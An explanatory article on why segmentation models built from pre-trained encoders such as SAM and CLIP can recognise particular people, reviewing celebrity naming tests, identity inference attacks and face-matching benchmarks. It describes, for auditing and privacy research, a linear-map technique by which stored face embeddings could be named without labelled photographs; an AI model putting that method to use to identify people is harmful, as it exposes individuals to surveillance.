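# Unintended recognition of individuals in image segmentation models: where it comes from, why it persists, and how it can be found and removed

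## How segmentation models are built from pre-trained parts

Image segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to a given object or kind of object. The result is a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever the object is and a 0 everywhere else. Doctors use masks to measure tumours, video editors use them to cut a person out of a background, and self-driving cars use them to separate the road from the pedestrians on it.

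These uses do not depend on who the people in the picture are. Yet researchers have found a segmentation system that can sometimes pick out a particular person when a user types that person's name. A likely cause is that developers usually build these systems from parts already trained on very large collections of images, or of images with text, which include a great many people.

### Encoders and embeddings

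Developers reuse the encoder more often than any other part. It turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, and it is trained so that similar inputs get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose an encoder turns one photograph of a dog into a = (1, 2, 2), another into b = (2, 1, 2), and a photograph of a bus into c = (2, −2, 1).

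The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists drawn as arrows from the same starting point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the two dogs, multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each arrow has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3×3), or about 0.89. For the first dog and the bus, the sum is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The scale runs from −1 to 1. The length of the arrows has no effect, so doubling every number in a would not change the similarity. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person could identify by looking at them, so finding out what an encoder has learned takes experiments.

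### The Segment Anything Model

The reference design in this field is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) aimed to build a foundation model for segmentation, meaning a model that developers train once on broad data and then reuse, adapt or build into other systems. SAM has an image encoder, a prompt encoder and a mask decoder. Many later variants still handle prompts as SAM does, according to the survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025).

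The image encoder does nearly all of the computing. It turns a 1024 by 1024 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of embeddings, one for each 16 by 16 pixel patch, with 256 numbers in each embedding. The encoder runs once per image, before the user asks for anything, so any information the embeddings contain about a face is there regardless of the user's request.

The prompt encoder turns the user's instruction into embeddings of the same length as the image embeddings. A click becomes the sum of a code for its position and a learned embedding for "inside the object" or "outside the object". A box becomes a pair of embeddings, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right corner. The mask decoder passes information from the prompt embeddings to the image embeddings and back in two rounds, then enlarges the grid and computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. A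 click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so for a single click the decoder produces three masks, each with an estimate of its quality. Once the image embedding exists, these steps take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser.

SAM's encoder went through two kinds of training. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, which hides a large share of an image's patches, for instance 75%, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. This method needs no labels. Meta then trained the whole of SAM on masks. The final dataset holds 11 million licensed photographs, released with faces blurred, and 1.1 billion masks with no categories or text attached. Human annotators marked objects in the early rounds, and Meta suggested that they choose things they could name, but it did not collect the names. Mintun and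 colleagues credit the mask training with the vast majority of SAM's capabilities. Neither kind of training links regions of an image to words, including people's names.

The public code for SAM does not accept text prompts, though descriptions of the model often get this wrong. For the 2023 paper, Meta did test text prompts as a proof of concept, using a modified version of SAM trained with the help of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used copy of SAM, has a documentation page, *SAM*, that lists points, boxes and masks as inputs and notes that the official repository does not seem to support text. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) describes SAM 1 and 2 as working from visual prompts and presents text input as new in SAM 3. Meta's later *SAM 3.1* also accepts text. To use text prompts with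 the original SAM, a user has to connect another model that can process words. A name typed into such a combination goes to that other model first, so any result applies to the combination rather than to SAM alone.

### Why developers reuse encoders, and what they change

The most obvious reason to reuse pre-trained parts is to save computation. Training SAM took 68 hours on 256 graphics processors, even though its encoder was already pre-trained. Labelled masks are also scarce in many fields, including medicine. *DINO-MVR* (2026) describes a medical segmentation method that needs few annotations because it derives its segmentations from DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder trained without labels.

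Broader training data also helps, sometimes where a specialized encoder might be expected to do better. *FROST* (2026), a method for segmenting aerial and satellite photographs, compared encoders while keeping the rest of the system constant. Encoders trained on satellite images did worse than encoders trained on general images at both model sizes tested. Developers of satellite software therefore have a practical reason to choose a general encoder, which has probably trained on many more faces than their software needs.

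After choosing an encoder, the developer must decide whether to alter it. A frozen part keeps its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Fine-tuning means training a pre-trained model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) explains that with a frozen encoder, only the newly added segmentation component is trained. An option between the two is to insert small trainable pieces, called adapters, into the encoder and leave its original parameters unchanged.

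Freezing the pre-trained encoder saves computation but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *CGEarthEye* (2025), which presents an encoder for satellite images, reports results for both freezing and full fine-tuning on three image classification datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on all three. For the largest model, the gap was more than 2% on a difficult dataset and under 0.8% on the other two, a loss many developers would accept to save computation.

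Fine-tuning can also modify only a small share of a model's parameters. *MultiMatte* (Hichri and Nigam, 2026) turned SAM 3 into a tool for removing backgrounds by modifying 19.49 million of its 860 million parameters, or 2.27%. Its mask quality score on one benchmark rose from 0.667 to 0.901. A system can therefore do something very different for its users even though the underlying model has changed little.

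One product may combine all of these treatments. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes four training stages: pre-training an encoder for images and text, pre-training a detector that finds objects, fine-tuning that detector, and training the part that follows objects through a video while the encoder is frozen. "Pre-trained" and "frozen" therefore describe a part at a particular stage, and a claim about where knowledge came from has to specify the stage.

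### What "recognising a person" can mean

People use the phrase "recognition of individuals" for at least three abilities. Face discrimination is telling whether two images show the same person, without using a name. Naming is connecting a person's appearance with their name. Acting on a name is responding to a name that a user supplies, which in segmentation means marking somebody.

A photo album that sorts pictures into piles, one pile per face, has face discrimination. Until the owner types in some names, it cannot name anyone. SAM 3 does something similar with video. Carion and colleagues describe its detector as "identity agnostic": given the word "person", it looks for everyone in the frame. A separate tracker then keeps each individual apart from the others as the film runs, and it never needs to know what any of them is called. (The tracker draws on a person's earlier position as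 well as on appearance, so good tracking does not prove that the encoder could match the same face across two unrelated photographs.)

A model can link a face to a name without showing this in its output. For example, a model trained on captioned photographs may place a politician's portrait close to the politician's name, as measured by cosine similarity, and still be unable to draw a mask. It may do this for hundreds of famous people yet be poor at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger.

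The case most easily mistaken for recognition is a system that responds to a name without recognising anyone. Suppose a system treats every personal name as a rough synonym for "person". Given a photograph of an actor alone on a beach and the actor's name, it marks the actor, but it would do the same for any other name. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues, 2024) guarded against this by showing its system nine faces at a time in the celebrity experiment that introduced the phrase "undesired knowledge".

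### Undesired knowledge

Undesired knowledge is information in a model that supports an ability its designers did not intend, here the recognition of particular people. Whether this information is undesired depends on the model's purpose. Someone searching family photographs for pictures of a grandmother needs software that can recognise her. A road-scene segmenter has to find pedestrians at a crossing, and identifying them does not help with that task. It also gives anyone with access to the footage and the model a way to look for named people.

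An application can also require one kind of recognition and not another. Meta plans video effects that creators can apply to a specific person in a clip. The software for these effects must track that person from frame to frame, but it doesn't need the person's name.

This definition is awkward to apply to foundation models because they have no single purpose. Mintun and colleagues see it as a strength that pre-trained models can power capabilities nobody imagined at the time of training, but the same openness also allows unwanted abilities. The word "undesired" is therefore best applied to a model within a particular system, and the developer has to write down what that system is for before anyone can test whether the model can do more than it should.

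A model can also hold information that does not appear in its output. For example, SAM outputs masks but never categories. When Mintun and colleagues averaged SAM's embeddings over the area of one mask and looked for the most similar masks in the same image, the nearest ones often showed objects of a similar kind. They call the match imperfect and the finding preliminary, but the embeddings held some information about kinds of object that SAM's masks do not show. Researchers often look for such information with a linear probe, which is a linear function they fit to the embeddings.

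The actor on the beach is the opposite case, where the system shows the behaviour without the knowledge. So a system's failure to respond to a name is weak evidence that its encoder holds no information about the person. If a probe does find such information, that is weak evidence that an ordinary user could extract it.

### Measures of recognition

Tests that involve names mostly use precision, recall and F1. Suppose 20 photographs include 5 of a certain singer, and a system given the singer's name marks 8 photographs, 4 of them correctly. Precision is the share of marked photographs that are right, 4/8 or 0.50. Recall is the share of the singer's photographs that the system found, 4/5 or 0.80. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low:

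F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

These numbers mean little without a baseline. A system with no knowledge of the singer that marked all 20 photographs would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

Face discrimination has its own measures, which come from testing face recognition software. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) defines them formally. To measure rank-1 accuracy, the tester compares each new image with a gallery containing one image of each person, then ranks the gallery images by similarity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of new images for which the top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. For example, 170 correct matches for 200 new images give a rank-1 accuracy of 85%.

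The rank-1 score depends heavily on the size of the gallery. Random guessing scores 10% with ten people and 0.1% with a thousand. In an older test by NIST, the US standards institute, the best algorithm reached about 92% on a database of 1.6 million criminal records, and accuracy fell steadily as the database multiplied in size.

The other standard measure uses pairs of images. The software gives each pair a similarity score and accepts it as a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts, and the true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a system that accepted every pair would have a true match rate of 100%. For that reason, Patrick Grother of NIST, in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), rejects stating accuracy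 as a single percentage.

Testers therefore fix the false match rate first. With 1,000 pairs of different people, for example, they can set the threshold so that exactly one pair passes, a false match rate of 0.1%. If 450 of 500 same-person pairs also pass, the true match rate is 90% at a false match rate of 0.1%. Comparing one face with 10,000 strangers at this strict threshold would still produce about ten false matches.

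## How image-text pre-training links faces to names

In Meta's experiment with text prompts for SAM, CLIP supplied the link between words and images. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. The training objective rewards a link between a face and a name whenever that link helps match a photograph with its caption, even though the objective has no term for people or their names.

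### Contrastive training step by step

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Their embeddings have the same length, so cosine similarity can compare an image with a caption. Each training step begins with a batch of N image-caption pairs. The encoders turn all the images and captions into embeddings, and the training program calculates the similarity of every image with every caption. This gives an N × N table of scores, in which s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, and the correct pairs lie on the diagonal.

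Training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores on the diagonal relative to the others. For image i, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / t) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / t) ]

Because the sum covers every caption in the batch, including the correct one, the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works as the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The number t is called the temperature, and a smaller t magnifies small differences in similarity. CLIP's training also computes the loss in the other direction, comparing each caption with all the images in the batch, and averages the two results.

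Suppose a batch contains two photographs from film premieres, each showing a woman of about 30 in a black dress in front of a poster. The captions, which use invented names, are "Maria Lund at the premiere" and "Nina Falk at the premiere". If the embeddings contain no information about who the women are, the first photograph is equally similar to both captions, with a score of, say, 0.29 for each. The fraction is then 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

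Now suppose that the image encoder represents something about Maria Lund's face, and that the text encoder places her name near it. The correct caption scores 0.30 and the other one 0.28. With 1/t = 100, the fraction becomes

exp(30) / (exp(30) + exp(28)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

and the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. A gap of only 0.02 in similarity has removed about four fifths of the loss.

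Real batches are much larger, but most of the extra captions hardly affect this calculation. A caption about a bus that scores 0.10 against the premiere photograph adds exp(10) to the sum, about two billionths of what the correct caption adds. Once a model can distinguish premieres from buses, nearly all of its remaining loss comes from captions of similar scenes, which in press photography often differ mainly by a name. Learning to name people therefore lowers the loss, although nobody set it as a goal.

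However, the loss rewards any feature that separates the captions, not just faces. If one photograph showed a man and the other a woman, the model might match them to their captions using only the gender suggested by the first names. It might also memorise one picture, including the poster and the dress, and fail on the next picture of the same woman. To find out whether CLIP has linked names to people's appearance, researchers have to test it on many photographs with many candidate names.

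### CLIP's celebrity test and the "person neurons"

OpenAI ran such a test early on. The tester writes a short text for each candidate name, such as "a photo of Maria Lund", and encodes it. CLIP's prediction for a photograph is the name whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no further training.

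*Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports how well CLIP named the people in about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. With the larger of its transformer-based image encoders, CLIP chose the right name for 59.2% of the photographs from a list of 100 names, and for 43.3% from a list of 1,000. Guessing would have scored 1% and 0.1%. Doubling the list to 2,000 names lowered accuracy only to 42.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that specialised face recognition software of the time did better, but CLIP had learned these names entirely from captions, as a by-product of its pre-training.

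Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for traces of this knowledge inside the image encoder. Each neuron in the encoder outputs a number, and the researchers searched for the kinds of image that made that number large. Some neurons responded to one person or character. The Spider-Man neuron, for instance, responded to photographs of the costumed hero, comic-book drawings and pictures of the word "spider". A face detector in an older network, used for comparison, responded to faces in general and hardly reacted to drawings or text.

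"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 images that activated this neuron to different degrees and labelled them by hand. At the highest activations, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Trump, including caricatures and campaign hats as well as portraits. Photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence activated the neuron more weakly. The neuron therefore responds to Trump as a subject, not only to his face, so a strong response does not by itself show that his face caused it.

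Goh and colleagues' explanation, which fits the premiere example, is that a picture of a politician speaking is hard to caption without knowing who the politician is. Whether a person gets their own neuron seems to depend partly on chance and partly on how often they appear in the data. OpenAI collected CLIP's data in 2019, and the researchers think data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

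The vast majority of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them through combinations of neurons with related meanings. It represents places in a similar way. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a companion article, reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, although a search for a San Francisco neuron had failed. An auditor who finds no neuron for a person therefore learns very little about whether the model can name that person.

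### Naming tests in 2026

*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) provides more recent measurements for CLIP and two similar models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP. MetaCLIP was trained on a different collection of web images. SigLIP uses a variant of the contrastive loss that scores each image-caption pair separately, and telling the two premiere captions apart lowers this loss too.

The photographs came from CFP, a dataset of 500 celebrities. In each of five rounds, the researchers set aside 1,500 photographs of 150 people for testing and had each model choose among all 500 names. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. The researchers put each name into four phrases, including "a portrait photo of [name]", and averaged the four embeddings.

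The researchers also ran a harder test that resembles a police watchlist. The list of names covered only half of the people in the test photographs, and the model had to reject the other half. They set the threshold so that 1% of the photographs of unlisted people passed, then counted how many photographs of listed people both passed and received the right name.

| Model | Right name ranked first | Right name in top ten | Watchlist test: listed people correctly named |
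|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.7% | 96.0% | 55.5% |
| MetaCLIP | 70.1% | 91.6% | 35.5% |
| SigLIP | 47.0% | 76.3% | 21.0% |

The watchlist results are closer to what would happen if someone typed a name into a system processing street footage, where most people would not be the person named. They are also less stable, with CLIP's 55.5% having a standard deviation of 12.6 points across the five rounds.

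The three models differ in training images, image encoder and loss, so the table doesn't show why SigLIP did worst. Rubab and colleagues used a smaller version of CLIP than the one that scored 59.2% among 100 names in OpenAI's test, so the higher score of 88.7% must come from their choice of people and photographs or their way of comparing the embeddings, not from an improvement in CLIP. The test photographs were new only to the other part of their study, described below. CLIP may well have trained on some of them, and it had almost certainly trained on other pictures of the same celebrities.

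### Attaching CLIP's names to another model's embeddings

The study's main purpose was to find out whether the links CLIP learns between names and faces could be combined with embeddings from face recognition software. Such software learns from faces and identity labels, and its embeddings are good for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It has no text encoder, so an operator can't compare its embeddings with a written name and normally needs a gallery of labelled photographs to name the person in a new one.

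Rubab and colleagues connected the two with a single linear map. They passed the same photographs through both models, so that each photograph had a face recognition embedding a and a CLIP embedding c. From a, the map predicts what c should be:

predicted c = (a − μ_a) W + μ_c

Here μ_a and μ_c are the average embeddings in the two models, and W is a matrix. The researchers fitted W by least squares on 3,500 photographs of 350 people, minimising the total squared distance between the predicted and actual CLIP embeddings. The fit took a few seconds and used no names. They then used W to predict CLIP embeddings for the 150 people set aside for testing, without running CLIP's image encoder, and compared these predictions directly with CLIP's embeddings of the 500 names.

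The best face recognition model, AdaFace-ViT, reached 63.0% in this way, and KPRPE reached 61.0%. Two older designs, ArcFace and the original AdaFace, reached about 17%. All four results are far above 0.2%, but they could have several explanations unrelated to the fitted map.

Two control experiments rule out some of these alternative explanations. In the "unaligned" control, the researchers compared the raw face recognition embedding with the names, changing only its length and scale to fit. This scored 0.1%, so the two models' embeddings are not already interchangeable. In the "random" control, they replaced W with a random matrix of the same shape. This also scored 0.1%, so the result did not come from the list of names, the averaging of phrases or simply transforming the embeddings. W cannot have stored the answers either, because no test person was among the 350 people used to fit it.

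Neither control rules out that the map transfers only general traits, such as sex, age and ethnic appearance, but a rough calculation makes this unlikely. If such traits divided the 500 names into 20 equal groups, a model that always found the right group would have to guess among 25 names and would be right 4% of the time. Even ArcFace was right four times as often. Many more and finer traits would improve the guess, but at 63% accuracy the distinction between general traits and identity matters little in practice.

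The type of network made a large difference. AdaFace-ViT and all three image-text models use a transformer, while ArcFace and the original AdaFace use an older convolutional design. A convolutional model trained with the same method and on the same faces as AdaFace-ViT reached 24.7%, against 63.0% for the transformer. The comparison is well matched, but it involves only one pair of models.

When the researchers extended the list from 500 to 4,000 names, KPRPE's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.5%. Some of the added names belonged to real celebrities, but others were random pairings of first and last names. CLIP has presumably learned no face for most of these random names, so they may be easier to rule out than celebrities' names.

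The same kind of map let users search face recognition embeddings with phrases such as "an old person". On UTKFace, a dataset with labels for age, sex and ethnicity, AdaFace-VIT's mapped embeddings had an average precision of 0.765, compared with CLIP's own 0.767 and about 0.28 for the controls. When mapped into an image generator's input, the embeddings also produced portraits with roughly the right age, hair and expression. But these were poor likenesses by face recognition standards, with a similarity to the original face of at most 0.16, compared with an average of about 0.5 for two real photographs of one person.

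The naming result is the most troubling of these for a company that stores face embeddings without names. Someone who obtained the embeddings, and could run the same face recognition model to fit the map, might name the well-known people among them without any labelled photographs. The map only connects what the face recognition model encodes about appearance to what CLIP has learned about names, so it works only for people whom CLIP already links to a name.

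### How exposure affects naming

If models learn names from captions, they should more easily name people who appear in more captioned photographs. Rubab and colleagues tested this on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older collection of news photographs in which some people appear once and others dozens of times. They used the number of photographs of each person in LFW as a stand-in for that person's presence on the web.

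| Photographs of the person in LFW | CLIP's own embeddings | KPRPE embeddings mapped into CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| 2–3 | 28.7% | 22.1% |
| 4–10 | 39.4% | 28.9% |
| 11–50 | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| More than 50 | 87.1% | 95.2% |

Accuracy rises at every step in both columns. The last row is less reliable because LFW contains only about a dozen people with more than 50 photographs. The mapped embeddings unexpectedly beat CLIP's own in that row, but this may be due to a few faces. CLIP correctly named 34.0% of the photographs in the whole of LFW, while the same model scored 88.7% on the celebrities in CFP, so measured accuracy depends heavily on which people are tested.

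The number of a person's photographs in LFW is also an imperfect measure of exposure. A film star may appear once in a collection of news pictures and thousands of times on the web. Such stars would raise the average in the first row, so 16.0% is not an estimate for people with a single photograph online.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* by controlling how many named photographs of each person their models were trained on. They started with a dataset of 2.8 million captioned images, in which the publishers had replaced people's names with general words such as "actor". They then added named photographs of 100 celebrities and trained 18 CLIP models from scratch, with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75 photographs per celebrity. They left out another 100 celebrities as a control group.

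The researchers tested each model with an identity inference attack, which checks whether the model can name a person to infer whether that person was in the training data. With 75 photographs per person, the test detected over 95% of the included celebrities and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. With ten photographs, it detected about two thirds. With one photograph, it still detected 24.9% on one of the model types. Because the researchers chose who went into the data, fame cannot explain the difference between the two groups.

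This test is more lenient than the one on LFW. It combines up to 30 photographs of a person and counts a success if the right name comes first for any one of 21 phrasings, so a detection rate of 24.9% does not mean that the model would correctly name the person in a quarter of new photographs. One picture among 2.8 million is also a much larger share of the data than one among 400 million. A comparison with a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs, helps show how much this matters. For that model, 25 to 50 photographs of a person were enough to detect about three in five people. The small models had a similar detection rate with ten photographs per person, but those ten were a share of the data some 30 to 60 times larger. The number of photographs therefore seems to matter more than their share, although the larger model also had a more powerful image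 encoder, which may explain part of the effect.

In both datasets, the detection rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found the same pattern for concepts in general, with CLIP-type models gaining about the same amount of accuracy each time a concept becomes ten times more frequent in the training data. If going from 10 to 100 photographs of a person added 20 percentage points to the detection rate, going from 100 to 1,000 would add another 20. A few dozen captioned photographs therefore improve recognition far more for someone who had none than for a celebrity who already had thousands.

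Two other studies, on different kinds of models, linked recognition to exposure in the training data. Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, showed pictures of 500 celebrities to five models that answer questions about images. The models named a celebrity more often if the name was common in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image-text pairs. The researchers also cut the people out of their pictures and placed them in front of unrelated landscapes, to see whether the models had relied on the setting. When the models were asked who the celebrity was, the naming rate of the model that had scored highest fell from 9.56% to 8.77%, and another model's rate fell from 7.21% to 4.94%. So the setting helps, in some models considerably, but the models can still name most of the celebrities they named before. The cut-outs included hair and clothing, so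 the test cannot separate their contribution from that of the face.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse direction, from a name to a face. It gave the names of 1,269 public figures to four image generators and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real ones. Resemblance increased with fame, measured by visits to a person's Wikipedia page, with a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. Squaring these values shows that fame accounts for only about 13% to 28% of the variation in resemblance, so it is a poor predictor for any one person.

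### What this means for private individuals

Web-scraped training data include people who are not famous. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. It estimates that the collection contains at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million images with real faces that the collection's automatic blurring missed. The paper does not test whether a model trained on these data could name anyone.

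The contrastive loss rewards a link between a face and a name only if the two occur together in the training data. A picture of a runner captioned "city marathon" gives the model no name to learn. Common names are also harder to link to a face, because if captions attach "John Smith" to hundreds of different faces, the name cannot lie close to all of them in the embedding space. Hintersdorf and colleagues assumed that each celebrity's name belonged to one person, which is reasonable for film stars.

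Evidence from less famous people supports the same conclusion. For the least famous tenth of their public figures, Alper and colleagues could barely distinguish the generators' responses to real names from those to invented ones. The generators mostly produced a plausible stranger of the sex and ethnicity that the name suggested. Even these people, unlike most private individuals, have a Wikipedia page and a published portrait.

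CLIP may still be able to name private people. The detections after a single photograph show that a model can sometimes learn a name from that little data, and many people with no public role have dozens of captioned pictures on the websites of employers, schools or sports clubs. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose celebrities partly because they needed many photographs of each person and partly because testing private people could itself violate their privacy. Both reasons apply to most research on this question, so the published accuracy figures come mainly from people with the most photographs online. A rate such as 88.7% is almost no evidence of how often a model would name someone with three captioned photographs online.

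## Telling faces apart without names

A model can tell faces apart without learning names. CLIP learned names from captions, while SAM was trained only to fill in hidden patches and draw masks. But if SAM's embeddings of two photographs of the same person tend to be closer together than its embeddings of photographs of two different people, its encoder holds some information about identity, and every developer who reuses the encoder gets that information too.

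### Why an encoder might learn more than its task

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, gave an early general account of this problem. They call it "overlearning" when a model trained on a simple task also learns to recognise sensitive things that the task does not involve. In one experiment, they collected about 74,000 small pictures of 500 people and trained a network to classify the faces as male or female. It was right for 98.8% of new pictures. They then trained a second network to predict which of the 500 people a picture showed from the numbers in the first network's last hidden layer. The second network was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

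Song and Shmatikov found that the early layers of a gender classifier and an identity classifier learned very similar features, and learned them early in training. The shape of a jaw, for example, helps to classify a face as male or female, but it also differs from one man to the next. This overlap may explain why the gender classifier's last layer still held more information about a face than it needed to choose between two answers.

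They argue that the extra information is hard to suppress for the same reason. They repeated the training with a simulated adversary that tried to identify the person from the last layer, and rewarded the network for defeating it. Identification fell only to 30.2%. Applying the strongest version of this method to the first layer instead reduced gender accuracy by 45 percentage points. They suggest that there may be no set of features that reveals a person's gender but not their identity.

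A second method, which limits how much the layer retains about the picture as a whole, gave slightly more encouraging results. It cut identification to 10.6% and lowered gender accuracy by only about one point. An attacker who learned to convert the censored numbers back into a more useful form could raise identification to 16.4%. The experiment shows that the information is hard to remove completely, but it doesn't show that removal always ruins the model.

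Similar reasoning applies to SAM. To fill in the hidden half of a face, a network benefits from representing features that vary between people, such as skin tone, hair and the shape of the visible eye. To outline one person in a crowd, it has to separate that person's hair and clothes, which also vary, from a neighbour's.

Research on animals shows that an encoder can learn to tell individuals apart without names or identity labels. *Self-supervised Learning on Camera Trap Footage Yields a Strong Universal Face Embedder* (2025) describes encoders trained on chimpanzee faces from wildlife cameras with the label-free method behind DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. On one test they re-identified individual chimpanzees 78% to 82% of the time, while the best model trained with labels did so 57% of the time. But these encoders specialised in faces, so their training encouraged detailed representations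 of faces far more than SAM's does.

A general encoder might carry less identity information because a feature that helps to find noses should be similar for everyone's nose. Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (2026), in *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, used DINOv3's embeddings to match small patches of one person's face to the closest patches in another's. The match belonged to the same part of the face 83.0% of the time, against 23.0% by chance. Even so, in the layer that separated the parts best, the average similarity between matching parts of two people's faces was only 0.41. This could reflect large differences between people, but pose and lighting could account for much of the variation.

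### SAM's score in a test of 41 models

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models on faces and irises without fine-tuning. They compared pairs of face photographs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The standard test on LFW, a collection of news photographs, has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs. The best model was OpenCLIP-H-14, a large open version of CLIP. It correctly matched 96.77% of the same-person pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of the different-person pairs.

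SAM's encoder needed an extra step, because it produces a 64 by 64 grid of embeddings instead of a single one for the whole picture. Sony and colleagues averaged the grid:

e_k = (1/4096) Σ_i Σ_j z_ijk, for k = 1, …, 256

Here z_ijk is the k-th number in the embedding at row i and column j. The result is a list of 256 numbers that describes what the picture contains but not where. Swapping two embeddings in the grid would leave the average unchanged, so the distance between a person's eyes affects the result only if the individual embeddings already reflect it. Background patches also count as much as face patches. The average may therefore contain much less information about a person than the full grid.

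The table shows true match rates at a false match rate of 1%. A model with no information about identity would score about 1%.

| Model | LFW | CFP, both faces frontal | CPLFW, different poses | AgeDB, 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H-14 | 96.8% | 83.0% | 35.7% | 20.8% |
| CLIP-B-32 | 84.1% | 79.1% | 19.6% | 7.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | 29.3% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| ViT-B-16, trained on object labels | 28.7% | 19.4% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
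| SAM-Base | 5.8% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| SAM-Large | 5.3% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| SAM-Huge | 4.9% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

On LFW, SAM-Base accepted 174 of the 3,000 same-person pairs, where chance would give about 30. Even so, the three SAM encoders had the lowest LFW scores of all the models compared. DINOv2, which like SAM did not learn from text, shows that training without names can produce much better face discrimination, even in an encoder that does not specialise in faces.

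CPLFW contains the same people as LFW, but the photographs in its same-person pairs differ more in pose. All the models did worse on it, and SAM fell almost to chance. The same happened with pairs of photographs taken 30 years apart. Little of what SAM's averaged embedding captures about a person stays the same when the viewpoint changes or the person ages by a few decades.

SAM did surprisingly well on one iris dataset, near-infrared close-ups of eyes from IIT Delhi. Its true match rates were 73% to 82%, higher than those of every CLIP model tested. Averaging evidently preserves some fine detail when an eye fills the picture. Cropping these pictures to the iris lowered SAM's scores by seven to nine points, so part of the result came from the surrounding eye. On a second iris dataset, SAM scored only 10% to 14%, about the same as CLIP.

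### What a linear map recovers from SAM

Cosine similarity can miss information that is present but faint. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, where the first depends on the lighting and the second on the person. Anna in bright light is (5, 1), Anna in dim light is (−5, 1), and Ben in bright light is (5, −1). The similarity between Anna and Ben in bright light is (25 − 1)/26, or 0.92, while the similarity between the two pictures of Anna is −0.92. Cosine similarity therefore groups these pictures by lighting, even though the second number identifies the person.

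Multiplying the first number by 0.1 in all three embeddings gives (0.5, 1), (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The two pictures of Anna now have a similarity of 0.6, while the bright picture of Anna and the picture of Ben have a similarity of −0.6. This linear map reduces the effect of the lighting without adding any information about Anna or Ben.

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, looked for maps like this between 14 models, several months before their study of naming. One of their pairs was SAM and InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images. As in the naming study, they fitted a matrix W by least squares, here to predict InternVL3's embeddings from SAM's. They fitted W on photographs of 70% of the people in a dataset, tested it on photographs of the other 30%, and averaged the results over five random divisions of the people.

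In the identification test, they mapped SAM's embedding of a test photograph into InternVL3's embedding space and searched a gallery for the closest InternVL3 embedding. In the verification test, they compared pairs of photographs at a false match rate of 1%. The table also shows the map from BLIP-2 to LLaVA, two models trained on images and text.

| Test | SAM to InternVL3: rank-1 before map | Rank-1 after map | True match rate after map | BLIP-2 to LLaVA: rank-1 after map | True match rate after map |
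|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFP | 0.7% | 63.6% | 13.3% | 98.1% | 82.5% |
| LFW | 0.7% | 46.2% | 9.7% | 98.7% | 91.6% |
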